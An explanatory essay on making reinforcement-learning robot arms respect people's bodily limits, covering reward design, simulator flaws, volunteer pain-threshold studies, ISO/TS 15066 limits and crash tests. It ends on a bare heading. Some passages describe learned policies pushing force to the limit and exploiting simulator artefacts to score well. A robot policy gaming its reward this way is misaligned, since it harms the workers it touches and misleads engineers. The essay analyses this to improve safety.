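# How robots trained by reinforcement learning can respect the bodily limits of the people beside them

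## Why a robot's reward leaves out the human body

Traditional industrial robots work inside cages that keep people out of reach. Over the past two decades manufacturers have added "cobots", lighter arms with rounded edges and extra sensors that work in the open, where a person may touch them on purpose or by accident. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that believing such an arm is safe in itself, as the name suggests, leads to inadequate safeguards. They report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for installing industrial robots, moves away from the idea of a collaborative robot. Now only an application can be called collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task program, in a space it shares with people.

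Engineers usually program such a robot movement by movement. Reinforcement learning replaces the programming with trial and error. The robot acts, a training program scores the result with a single number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's policy, which is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, defines the aim as choosing the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

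V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action the policy picks, R is the reward, and E is an average over the possible random outcomes. Whatever R omits has no effect on the total. A bodily limit is the most force, pressure, closeness or strain a person should be subjected to. It influences the robot only if someone writes it into R or enforces it by other means.

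The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Some are starting to run learned policies. In November 2025 the robot maker AgiBot announced its first use of reinforcement learning on an active production line, a pilot with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, according to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025). The following June the company ran humanoid robots for six days on a Longcheer line where people also worked. AGIBOT (2026) reported 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, but did not state how it had trained the robots. Its figures cover hours, tasks and output, but not the force or distance between a robot and a worker.

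### A small part on an open palm

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot arm to take a small part, such as a screw, from a worker's open palm, and rewards it for reaching the hand quickly. The policy receives nine numbers (the gripper's position, the hand's position and the gripper's velocity) and outputs a small displacement in three dimensions, with a capped length. In the simplest of the rewards the paper compares, the arm loses points at each step equal to its remaining distance from the hand, and gains 500 points on arrival. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward's value by one per cent for each step of delay.

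Early in training the arm moves more or less at random. Suppose that one attempt reaches the part in 60 steps, slowing down over the last few centimetres, and another reaches it in 20, at full speed to the end. Discounted to the start of the attempt, the bonus is worth 500 × 0.99⁶⁰, about 274 points, in the slow attempt and 500 × 0.99²⁰, about 409 points, in the fast one. The slow attempt also incurs the distance penalty 40 more times. Over thousands of attempts, the algorithm therefore shifts the policy towards the movements of the fast one. Braking takes extra steps and adds no reward, so training removes it, and the arm learns to take its largest possible step every time until the palm stops it.

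The usual model of a collision between a robot and a hand treats them as two masses with a spring, the soft tissue, between them. In Zanella and colleagues' version, the energy in the spring at maximum compression grows with the square of the closing speed, and the force grows with the square root of that energy, so an arm that arrives twice as fast presses twice as hard. The model ignores the motors, which may keep pushing after the first touch.

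A robot can hurt someone even if its reward doesn't favour hard contact. Two attempts that take the same path in the same time score the same, however hard each presses on a hand beneath the part. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the general pattern, in which an objective that covers one aspect of the world implies indifference to the rest, and a machine that optimises it may disrupt the rest for even a tiny gain. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) formalises this for a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Under the paper's assumptions, continued optimisation can push the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. A real arm has a top speed, so the damage it can do is limited, unlike in the theorem. But gentleness and speed do compete for the same time steps, and the reward includes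 only speed. In Mulkana and colleagues' simulation, 52% of runs with the reach-only reward exceeded a 50-newton limit.

### What the simulator fails to show

Mulkana and colleagues trained their arm in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. Their simulated hand is a flat plane with a mass of half a kilogram and a coefficient of friction, and the simulation uses rigid-body physics. They mention no stiffness for the hand, and without it a simulation can't distinguish the fleshy base of the thumb from a bony knuckle. They consider correct mass and friction enough for the simulation to resemble a real hand closely. That is hard to reconcile with the two-mass model, in which the peak force depends on the stiffness of the tissue as much as on the masses.

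The contact force in such a simulator also depends heavily on the numerical method. *CLASH* (2026) explains that exact rigid contact takes a lot of computation and is prone to instability, so physics engines relax it. Some simplify the law of friction, which can point the friction force in the wrong direction. Others make contact springier, which lets bodies sink slightly into each other. *CLASH* still describes the results as a useful approximation of the state after an impact. That may be enough for a robot pushing a box, but for a human hand the peak force matters, and the simulator can get it quite wrong even when the hand's speed after the collision is right.

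Learning makes the simulator's errors worse, because reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit numerical artefacts (*Physical AI*, 2026). Even if the reward penalised force, a policy that approached quickly would score well if the simulator underestimated the force.

The usual measures of success don't reveal the problem either. Of the five rewards that Mulkana and colleagues compared, the reach-only version produced the highest cumulative reward, and the researchers found its violations because they also recorded force. He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, found a similar gap in robot-assisted bathing. They object that simulated people are often rigid or replay recorded motion, so that a push neither dents nor moves them. Their own simulated patient has soft tissue and joints that give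 way, and they tuned it to measurements on a medical manikin. A scripted controller, in which a language model picks the movements, completed 102 of 140 trials. The count fell to 79 when the researchers also required the right body region and a safe force, so an ordinary success count would have included 23 trials that failed these requirements. However, this controller was not trained by reinforcement learning, and the measurements came from a manikin rather than a patient.

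### Three senses of "unstated"

An unstated limit is a bodily limit that is missing from the reward. Limits are left out for different reasons, and the possible remedies depend on the reason.

Some bodily limits are published in tables. IFA, the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, developed medical and ergonomic requirements for workplaces with collaborative robots. IFA's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how these moved from a German recommendation into ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplements the robot standard and lists maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. Anyone who trains the palm-reaching arm without these limits is leaving out information they could have looked up.

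Other limits are common knowledge and appear in no table. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) gives two examples: a robot should not point a knife at a person or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Such rules are hard to list exhaustively. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, a compliance officer at the manufacturer Universal Robots, asked whether a weak, force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. A force table does little to answer that question. The arm at the palm might pose a similar problem if it gently dragged a screw point-down across the skin. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes test scenarios that its researchers generated from real hospital injury reports. Such reports supply some of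 this knowledge, but only after people have been hurt.

Some limits also differ from person to person, and nobody knows them in advance. Samarathunga (2025), in *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Setting*, reviewed fifteen years of work on human–robot collisions and criticised existing thresholds for being based on a narrow demographic range. When Mulkana and colleagues tested their robot arm with twelve people, some consistently let it press harder than others did. The researchers think hand position and individual comfort explain the difference, though they measured force and left comfort ratings to future work.

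An engineer can copy a table of bodily limits straight into a reward, but has to get people to state their common knowledge about the body before using it. For a personal limit, the engineer has to either measure the individual worker or set a margin wide enough to cover almost everybody, which slows the robot down for everyone.

### Contact, distance and strain

Contact limits concern pain and injury, and they depend heavily on whether the body part can move away. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part is free to recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it against something else. COVR's safety-test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* reproduces these definitions. If a robot arm hits a worker's palm in mid-air, it knocks the hand away and the load ends in a moment. If the back of the hand is resting on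 a bench, the same motion squeezes the hand between the arm and the bench.

*Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* describes how force builds when a robot presses on a body part that cannot move away, such as a hand on a bench. At first, the robot's motion controller registers the resistance as a velocity error and compensates for it, so the arm keeps pushing and the force rises. The robot begins an emergency stop only when the force or torque crosses a threshold, and the arm then still needs some distance to brake.

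The specification also divides contact by time, classing the first 500 milliseconds of the recorded force as transient and everything after that as quasi-static. The two criteria can conflict. The hand on the bench cannot move away even at the start of contact, yet the first half-second still counts as transient. Zanella and colleagues see a typical collision as having both phases, a brief impact and then sustained pressure, and the specification allows higher loads during the impact.

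Distance limits are based on how fast people move and react. The gap a robot must keep depends on how far a person can travel while the robot detects them and stops. Speed and separation monitoring uses this principle to slow or stop the robot before a person can reach it. This safeguard can apply during the approach, when the worker may lean forward or put out the other hand, but not in the last centimetres above the palm, where the task requires contact.

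Strain builds up over many handovers, even if no single one hurts. The worker must hold out a hand wherever the arm collects the part, perhaps hundreds of times in a shift. Strain includes posture, load and fatigue, as well as mental workload, which reviews cited by He and colleagues link to a robot's motion, rhythm and predictability. The reward leaves out strain because it covers too short a time. In Mulkana and colleagues' simulation, the trained arm finishes a reach in about half a second and no attempt lasts longer than 150 steps, whereas a worker's shoulder may take hours to become sore.

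### Where a limit can enter

Hardware comes first. A light arm with rounded edges brings less mass to a collision and spreads the load, whatever its policy commands.

The reward is the obvious place for someone who trains policies to account for bodily limits, but gains elsewhere in the reward can offset a safety penalty. The safety term in Mulkana and colleagues' reward simplifies to 50 − F, where F is the contact force in newtons. It drops by one point per newton both below and above the 50-newton limit, so crossing the limit is treated like any other increase in force. The arrival bonus loses one per cent of its 500 points with each step of delay. If the two terms have equal weight, contact lasts a single step and nothing else counts, arriving one step sooner offsets about five newtons of extra force. A heavier weight on safety reduces the amount of force that faster arrival can offset,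 but doesn't remove the trade-off.

A constraint is meant to stop the policy from trading force on a person for more reward. In the standard formal version, a constrained Markov decision process, the designer takes force out of the reward and gives it a separate budget. The policy must then maximize reward within that budget.

A safety filter, or shield, sits outside the policy and checks every command. Mulkana and colleagues' filter limits the kinetic energy of the moving gripper to 0.30 joules, which gives a top speed of about 0.8 metres per second for the mass they use, 0.93 kilograms. The filter slows faster commands without changing their direction. The researchers chose the energy limit empirically and describe the safety envelope as independent of the hand. The energy limit is independent of the hand, but the force produced by a given energy still depends on the tissue the gripper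 hits and on whether there is a bench underneath.

In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) divide the field into safety while the robot learns and safety while it works. A penalty in the reward acts through training, whereas a filter can act in both periods. They also describe compliant control, in which the policy chooses a target and a stiffness, and a lower-level controller lets the arm yield under pressure. In their account, a useful force limit bounds other quantities besides the peak, such as how quickly the force rises and its impulse (force added up over time).

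Changing the layout of the workplace is sometimes the best option. If the worker hands over the part away from any hard surface, an arm that would have clamped the worker's hand against that surface only bumps it. The worker can also drop the part into a tray, so that the arm doesn't need to touch a hand.

To choose among these measures, a designer needs to know the body's limits and which safeguards keep a robot within them. For contact, researchers have pressed on volunteers until pressure became painful, and have used crash tests and tissue experiments to find where injury begins. Samarathunga found that this work relied too heavily on simplified quasi-static models and had explored transient contact less well. Standards bodies have turned some of these measurements into rules. Theorists have worked out what constrained learning can guarantee, and engineers have tested learned policies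 in simulation and with people. Other researchers have tried to infer limits from what people do and say. There are also studies that track posture, fatigue and strain over a working day, and accident registers and case reports that record injuries caused by robots.

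## Experiments on volunteers: where contact begins to hurt

Pain onset is the load at which pressure first becomes slightly painful. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons why ISO/TS 15066 refers to pain. First, nobody had accurate figures for mild injury, and ethics restricts the experiments that would supply them. Second, pain begins at lower loads than injury, so a robot that stays below the pain level should not injure anyone either. The experiments that measure pain onset also show how much it varies between people, and therefore how well a single number can represent them all.

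### Pressing and striking volunteers

Older limits came from literature studies and random laboratory tests, according to *Pain threshold map*, a page of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). DGUV then paid for a systematic study at the University of Mainz, which ran from 2011 to 2014. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, pressed on 29 body sites of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. They measured each site three times with an algometer, a device that pushes a probe against the skin and records the force. Theirs increased the force at a steady rate, and a thin film on the probe measured how the pressure was distributed underneath.

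At the chewing muscle, the median pain threshold was 15 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a large bottle of water, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 9 and 26 N. At the pad of the non-dominant forefinger, the median was 58 N and the same percentiles were 35 and 102 N. In 12,047 measurements, the team found 16 small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf of ten people, all from the second round onwards. They concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping in healthy people.

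Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, also tested blows. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports on its studies from 2015 to 2019, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same data further. In all, 112 people took part, and tests at 28 body sites produced about 29,000 observations.

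In the clamping tests, an experimenter strapped the body part into a rigid support and turned a hand crank that drove the probe forward at about a millimetre per second. The volunteer held a three-position switch. The middle position let the crank move the probe, and pushing it further made the probe spring back at once. After practice runs in telling pain from discomfort, volunteers released the probe this way when the pressure became slightly painful. They wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not see or hear the load coming and tense their muscles.

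For the blows, the experimenter released a pendulum from a set height, caught it on the rebound and released it again from slightly higher about five seconds later. The speed rose in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, up to 1.25. Most sites received blows from two pendulum masses, of about 6 and 16 kilograms. The volunteer said "stop" when a blow hurt. Because a blow is over before anyone can react, the true threshold lies somewhere between the last painless blow and the first painful one, and the researchers took the midpoint. If the hardest blow did not hurt, they recorded its force as the threshold, which underestimates the true value for those volunteers.

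Both kinds of test used two probes. One was an aluminium block 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, a "semi-sharp" shape that represents the edge of a tool or gripper. The other was a foam disc 30 millimetres across, used to test blunt contact.

Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea have since run three smaller studies, all on men. Park and colleagues pressed on 15 sites on 90 men aged 20 to 50, using a probe the same size as the aluminium block. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 29 sites on 40 men in their twenties. They recorded the load at which pain began, then kept pressing until the volunteer could bear no more. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a collaboration with Fraunhofer IFF, used a pendulum of about 13 kilograms on the upper arms and thighs of 37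 men aged 19 to 32. The volunteers were not strapped down, so the arm or leg could move away as it would in a workplace.

The laboratories asked volunteers to stop at different levels of pain. Fraunhofer's volunteers stopped at slight pain. Park and colleagues told theirs to stop at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they explained as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. That is probably a later stopping point, which would raise their thresholds somewhat.

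### What moves the threshold

The palm of the non-dominant hand shows how much depends on the manner of contact. These are Behrens and Pliske's figures for the force at which pain began:

| Contact with the palm | Lowest | Median | 75th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping, aluminium block | 9.2 N | 43.3 N | 73.6 N | 200.6 N |
| Clamping, foam disc | 6.4 N | 100.2 N | 164.6 N | 524.8 N |
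| Blow, aluminium block | 33.1 N | 154.7 N | 208.2 N | 351.3 N |
| Blow, foam disc | 66.9 N | 236.4 N | 364.2 N | 768.3 N |

The 50-newton limit that Mulkana and colleagues used for their palm-reaching arm looks cautious compared with most of these rows, but it exceeds the median threshold for a small metal edge pressing into a hand that lies on a bench.

To separate the two influences, Behrens and Pliske fitted a model to the logarithm of the force:

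ln F = β₀ + β₁ · (blow or clamping) + β₂ · (blunt or semi-sharp) + a term for each person

Because the model uses logarithms, the exponential of each coefficient is a multiplying factor. At the non-dominant palm, β₁ is 0.538, so it takes e^0.538, or about 1.7, times as much force for an impact to hurt as for clamping. It takes about 2.7 times as much force for the blunt probe to hurt as for the semi-sharp one (β₂ = 0.997). Both effects were statistically significant at all 28 sites, but their size varied. At the abdomen, the factors are 1.3 and 2.1. A single conversion factor between clamping and impact for the whole body will therefore be wrong in many places.

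Behrens and Pliske attribute the effect of shape to how the spinal cord adds up pain signals. The cord passes the signals on once their sum crosses a threshold, which a few strong signals from a sharp edge can reach as easily as many weak ones from a broad surface. Safety limits therefore include both a pressure limit p for small contacts and a force limit F for large ones. The permitted force on a contact area A is p × A until that product reaches F, and F for larger areas.

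Straps also seem to matter, though the evidence is thinner. The unstrapped Korean volunteers tolerated more force at the thigh and upper arm than Fraunhofer's strapped ones. The two studies also differed in the shape and material of the impactor and in the sex of the volunteers, so freedom to move may explain only part of the gap. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, the Korean study, reports a higher threshold at the upper arm than at the thigh, whereas Fraunhofer's medians for blunt blows were 88.1 N at the upper arm and 154.9 N at the thigh. Fraunhofer's figures are the broadest available for blows, but they come from body parts that could not recoil. Behrens and colleagues argue that the pendulum's rebound imitates a free impact, but concede that an exact imitation would need a different pendulum mass for each body part.

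Differences between people are larger than most of these effects, and in the Mainz study they accounted for most of the variation. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports higher thresholds in men than in women and in metal workers than in other people, with age playing only a minor role. The other laboratories only partly agree. Fraunhofer found no significant difference between industrial workers and others, and dropped its plan to recruit a fixed share of industrial workers. Park and colleagues found that thresholds at every body site were lower in men under 30 than in older men, by up to about a third. If that holds generally, the two later Korean studies tested a rather sensitive age group.

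Behrens and colleagues at Fraunhofer found a significant difference between men's and women's pain thresholds in some body regions, including the breastbone and the upper arm, but not in others, such as the forehead and the forefinger. They note that a study needs at least 41 men and 41 women for a 70% chance of detecting the difference. Most of their groups had 20 to 40 people in total, so the group tested at the forehead may just have been too small to show one.

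A person's threshold is steadier than these spreads suggest. Park and colleagues found fair to good agreement between repeated measurements at 13 of their 15 sites, but poor agreement at the back of the hand. An employer could therefore measure each worker's threshold at the few sites a robot is likely to touch, which would be more useful than any average.

### A limit that already hurts most people

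A standard must set one value per body site, so its drafters have to choose from the range of measured thresholds. DGUV describes how they selected specific pressures from the Mainz distribution. The convention in ISO/TS 15066 is to use the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds, and Fraunhofer followed it.

When a contact limit is set at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, about three quarters of the people tested already feel pain at that limit. Only the least sensitive quarter, who have the highest thresholds, still feel nothing worse than pressure.

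Fraunhofer collected 194 readings from about 40 people of the force at which blunt clamping of the abdomen began to hurt. The lowest threshold was 5.2 N, about the weight of half a litre of water. The median was 35.5 N, and the highest was 157 N, the weight of a 16-kilogram load. The 75th percentile was 62.8 N, which Behrens and Pliske round to a limit of 60 N. A robot that presses with 60 N complies with that limit, but its force is about 70% above the median threshold and more than 11 times the lowest.

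In Behrens and colleagues' summary, the specification aims to ensure that unintended contact does not cause stress beyond the onset of pain. The rule is hard to reconcile with that aim because it allows contact that causes such stress for most people.

A mixed group also conceals differences between its members. Behrens and colleagues describe the share of people whom a load y already hurts with the formula

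share(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) / α))

where x is 0 for women, 1 for men and something in between for a mixed workforce. For blunt clamping of the breastbone they estimate β₀ = 3.61, β₁ = 0.64 and α = 0.30. Assuming a workforce that is 70% male, they arrive at a limit of 79 N. Put 79 N back into the formula for each sex separately, and it already hurts about 93% of women but only 60% of men. A limit calculated for women alone would be about 51 N.

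One reason to accept a limit that hurts is that a lower limit makes the robot slower. In the two-mass model of a collision, force rises in proportion to speed, so cutting the force limit cuts the robot's permitted speed by the same factor. For blunt blows to the abdomen, the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds Fraunhofer measured was 81.5 N, and the lowest threshold was 19.4 N. A robot that had to avoid hurting even the most sensitive volunteer would have to move at less than a quarter of the speed that the 75th percentile allows. Behrens and colleagues expect even the present pain limits to make robots slow, and ask whether the lost productivity is justified when bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the load.

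The other reason is that the tests did little harm. Fraunhofer's volunteers suffered no injuries, and the only skin damage in the 2024 pendulum trial was redness on the thigh in two cases. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* cites this as support for the 75th percentile. This support is weaker than it seems because each volunteer stopped at his own pain threshold. Those with low thresholds never received a blow at the 75th percentile, so the trial cannot show what such a blow would do to them.

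Han and colleagues come closer to testing this, since they pressed every volunteer well past the onset of pain. At the abdomen, the 75th percentile of the force was 36.6 N at pain onset and 148.8 N at the maximum pain the men could bear. A few men had redness or bruising, but none needed hospital treatment. The researchers propose basing limits on maximum bearable pain, which would let robots work faster. They rule out skin reactions of grade three or above in the text, yet two of their sample photographs are graded that high. Their sample of 40 healthy men in their twenties is also a narrow basis for a rule that would expose a whole workforce to pain close to the limit of what people can bear.

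The right force limit depends on how often contact happens. Muttray and colleagues write that clamping should remain an unwanted event and not become a permitted and frequent part of the work. A moment of pain without injury may be acceptable in a rare accident, but the arm that collects screws from a worker's palm touches the worker at every handover. If an engineer gives its learning algorithm the 75th percentile of pain thresholds as a force limit, and harder contact saves time, training will push the policy towards using all the force allowed. Most workers would then feel pain hundreds of times a shift, even though the robot never exceeded the limit. A percentile near the bottom of the distribution makes more sense for intended contact.

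### The dispute over pressure

Fraunhofer tested a control group of 11 people to check that its clamping method reproduced the Mainz results. It did so for force but not for pressure. The medians for two sites show the pattern:

| Site | Force, Mainz | Force, Fraunhofer | Peak pressure, Mainz | Peak pressure, Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 15 N | 14.2 N | 66 N/cm² | 26.2 N/cm² |
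| Forefinger pad, non-dominant | 58 N | 47.2 N | 185 N/cm² | 53.4 N/cm² |

At the chewing muscle, the Mainz and Fraunhofer forces differ by about 5%, but the Mainz pressure is two and a half times Fraunhofer's. The resulting limits also differ. For the non-dominant palm, the clamping limit is 260 N/cm² from the Mainz data and 70 N/cm² from Fraunhofer's control group. *From Head to Toe*, a workshop presentation by Behrens and Elkmann (2019), compares preliminary versions of the two lists and marks the significantly high deviations.

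The choice matters most for small contacts. If a corner of the gripper presses evenly on half a square centimetre of palm, the Mainz limit allows 130 N and Fraunhofer's allows 35 N. Both lists also cap the force at 160 N, and above about 2.3 square centimetres that cap is the stricter limit in both, so they agree.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with only 11 people. Pooling both hands, Behrens and colleagues later put the 95% confidence interval for the palm limit at 45 to 78 N/cm², far below 260. A difference in measurement is more likely. If 58 N were spread evenly over the cross-section of the block, the pressure would be about 30 N/cm². The Mainz median for the fingertip is six times that, while Fraunhofer's peak is only about twice its own average. The laboratories therefore report similar forces but differ on how concentrated the load was.

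A film has trouble measuring peak pressure. It did not cover the whole face of the probe, so both teams estimated the missing values from neighbouring ones. *Pressure pain thresholds*, a journal article on the Mainz data by Geissler, Letzel and colleagues, reports that pressure on soft tissue was highest around the probe's corners, where the film has to bend at the edges and small errors can have large effects. The Mainz figures could therefore be too high. Fraunhofer also blurred the pressure images to remove noise, as the manufacturer advises, and rescaled the values to match the measured force. Blurring flattens narrow peaks, so Fraunhofer's figures could be too low. Behrens and colleagues began a computer simulation to check the estimates, but the money ran out, and they say they are uncertain whether the estimates are correct.

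The apparatus may also have differed. Behrens and Pliske write that they used the same algometer as Mainz, but the Mainz report describes an automatic device that increased the force linearly, while Fraunhofer's experimenter turned a crank. This difference should have changed the forces as well as the pressures, yet the forces barely differed between the two studies.

Other evidence supports the lower values. For the palm, the 75th percentile was 118.6 N/cm² in Park and colleagues' study, even though they stopped at a later point, and 87.5 N/cm² for the non-dominant palm in Han and colleagues' study. The 75th percentile for the most pressure Han and colleagues' volunteers could bear there was 273.4 N/cm², so the Mainz limit for the onset of pain is close to what these men found unbearable. The Mainz values are also hard to reconcile with Fraunhofer's results for blows. If the two are combined,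 19 of the 29 sites tolerate less pressure in a brief blow than in slow clamping, the reverse of what the force measurements show. If the control group's values are used instead, every site tolerates more pressure in a blow.

Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and strongly recommend the control group's values for future standards. The Mainz pressures were already in ISO/TS 15066 when they made this recommendation. Geissler and colleagues come closest to defending the Mainz limits. They argue that peak pressure could be relevant to the onset of pain and that studies should account for it. They advise caution at the spine, breastbone, forehead and abdomen, where peak pressure varied more within the same person, but not at the palm or fingertip.

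Until someone validates the film readings independently, the lower pressures are the safer choice for a robot with small or hard contact surfaces. The force thresholds are more reliable, provided that an engineer uses those measured with a similar shape. A pressure limit also depends on the film and software used to measure it, so using different ones in a workplace test may change whether a robot passes, even if its contact with the worker's hand is the same.

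### People and places missing from the data

Fraunhofer struck volunteers on the seventh cervical vertebra, the bony point at the base of the neck, but left out the neck muscle on medical advice. Nerve tracts that control vital functions run close to the muscle, and a volunteer might have lost consciousness and fallen. Fraunhofer's published limits for the muscle are therefore estimates. In 2019 Behrens and Pliske set them a tenth above the values for the chewing muscle, and in 2022 Behrens and colleagues set them a fifth above those for the temple. The Mainz and Korean researchers pressed slowly on the neck muscle. Among the 87 men whose results Park and colleagues could use, the thresholds there ranged from 24.4 to 447 N/cm², the widest spread of any site they tested. None of these studies struck the neck muscle, so the limit for a blow to it has not been measured directly.

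Everywhere else, the researchers loaded a single, carefully located spot on each body part. Behrens and colleagues warn that pain thresholds vary substantially even within small regions, so the limits may not hold a few centimetres from the tested spots. Fraunhofer did not test women on the chest muscle, out of respect for personal boundaries, so its limits for that site come only from men.

The experiments also left out children and older people. Fraunhofer accepted only people of working age, which in Germany means 16 to 67, and the oldest Mainz volunteer was 66. These samples suit a factory, but they don't directly support applying the same limits to a robot that bathes an 80-year-old patient or hands a toy to a child.

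The shortage of volunteers with health problems is the gap most likely to matter at work. Fraunhofer's doctors turned away anyone whose condition might cause complications or distort the results. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma, allergic disease or disorders of the muscles and joints, all common among working people. They also strongly recommended six hours' sleep the night before and tested the men when they were rested and fed. Muttray and colleagues warn that their thresholds do not readily transfer to people who are ill. A worker with nerve damage from diabetes might feel pain late or not at all, so pain would give that worker little warning of injury.

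## Crash tests and tissue experiments: where injury begins

Pain onset is a useful limit only where pain comes well before injury. Researchers can learn little about injuries from a knife, the edge of a metal sheet or a two-tonne robot by testing with small blocks and foam discs. They can't deliberately injure volunteers, so they use substitutes. Crash-test dummies record acceleration, force and chest compression, but don't show cuts or bruises. Dead animal tissue shows cuts and tears, but doesn't reliably show bruising. Researchers use human cadavers to measure how much force breaks a bone. A factory can also test its own robot with a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of a body part.

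### Robots at a car-crash centre

Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a robot arm at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes how the 14-kilogram arm struck a frontal-crash dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The arm's effective mass, the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact, was about 4 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) reports further tests in which three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms struck a simplified version of the dummy's head.

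The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion, a score from car testing:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) · (average acceleration of the head between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g), and the interval lasts at most 36 milliseconds in the version the team used. A score of 650 corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, every robot scored in the lowest band, "very low". Even at 3.7 metres per second, the heaviest robot had a 3.6% chance of causing a serious head injury by this measure. Haddadin and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of robot impacts entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. Because of the exponent, that mistake makes a score about 300 times too high.

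The scores of the 235-kilogram and 2,350-kilogram robots barely differed, because a free head bounces away before the rest of the robot's mass can do more harm. In the two-mass model of a collision, the force depends on the combined mass m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), which can never exceed the smaller of the two masses. If a head weighs 4.5 kilograms, the combined mass is 4.2 kilograms for the lighter robot, whose effective mass is 67 kilograms, and 4.5 kilograms for the heavier one, whose effective mass is 1,870 kilograms. The force therefore rises by only about 3%.

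These reassuring scores are of little use for judging lesser injuries, and a robot could get a good score and still break someone's cheekbone. Car tests usually begin at about 10 metres per second, and their scores separate life-threatening injuries from others. The DLR team recorded contact forces high enough to break bones in the face. In its simulations, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second could break any of the facial and skull bones examined except the forehead, which generally withstood blows up to about 2 metres per second.

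A quick reaction doesn't prevent this, because the force of a blow to the head peaks and fades within 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the team found no collision detection fast enough to soften it. A soft cover did help. Without one, the robot has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone, so a safeguard for a learned policy has to limit the robot's approach speed as well as its response to contact.

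### Clamping and sharp tools

Mass matters far more when the body part can't move away. Haddadin and colleagues simulated each robot hitting a clamped head or chest at 2 metres per second and then braking as hard as it could:

| Robot's weight | Force on upper jaw | Compression of chest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1,200 N | 14 mm |
| 54 kg | 2,200 N | 31 mm |
| 235 kg | 5,100 N | 66 mm |
| 2,350 kg | 23,600 N | 228 mm |

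The upper jaw breaks at about 660 N, so every robot in the table would break it, although the lightest stayed just below that force at 1 metre per second. The heaviest compresses the chest by roughly the chest's whole depth, which the injury scale rates as fatal. A clamped body has to absorb the robot's movement until the robot stops, and heavy robots need more distance to brake. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) cites this braking distance as the reason for studying clamping and calls for countermeasures, especially for larger robots.

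A light robot can also exert a dangerous force if its arm is almost straight. In that pose, turning the elbow moves the hand only slightly, so the same motor torque produces a much larger force. In theory, the force grows without limit as the arm straightens. The team calculated that a slow-moving light arm could break a clamped upper jaw if contact began within 27 centimetres of full stretch. Collision detection reduced this distance to about 2 centimetres, assuming that the robot stopped instantly. Limiting the force on a person therefore requires a policy to avoid nearly straight poses as well as limit motor torques. The researchers thought that avoiding these poses would do little to restrict ordinary work.

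Sharp tools can injure people with much less force than blunt contact. In forensic studies that Haddadin and colleagues cite, the average force needed to push a knife into skin was 76.5 N when the skin was bare and 173.2 N when it was covered by three layers of clothing. The 2006 robot standard allowed a robot to work with people if it met any one of three conditions, including a static force of at most 150 N. A robot could therefore comply while pressing a knife with almost twice the average force needed to pierce bare skin. Haddadin and colleagues thought the standard too strict for blunt contact, but conceded that tools would require even lower thresholds.

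They later tested tools on biological tissue, as Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) describe in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*. In a preliminary trial, a robot pushed a kitchen knife into a block of silicone at 0.25 metres per second, the speed the standard recommended. A knife moving this slowly is still dangerous if the motors keep pushing. When the robot did not react to the collision, the blade sank in 35 millimetres and the force reached 220 N.

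### From injury data to a speed limit

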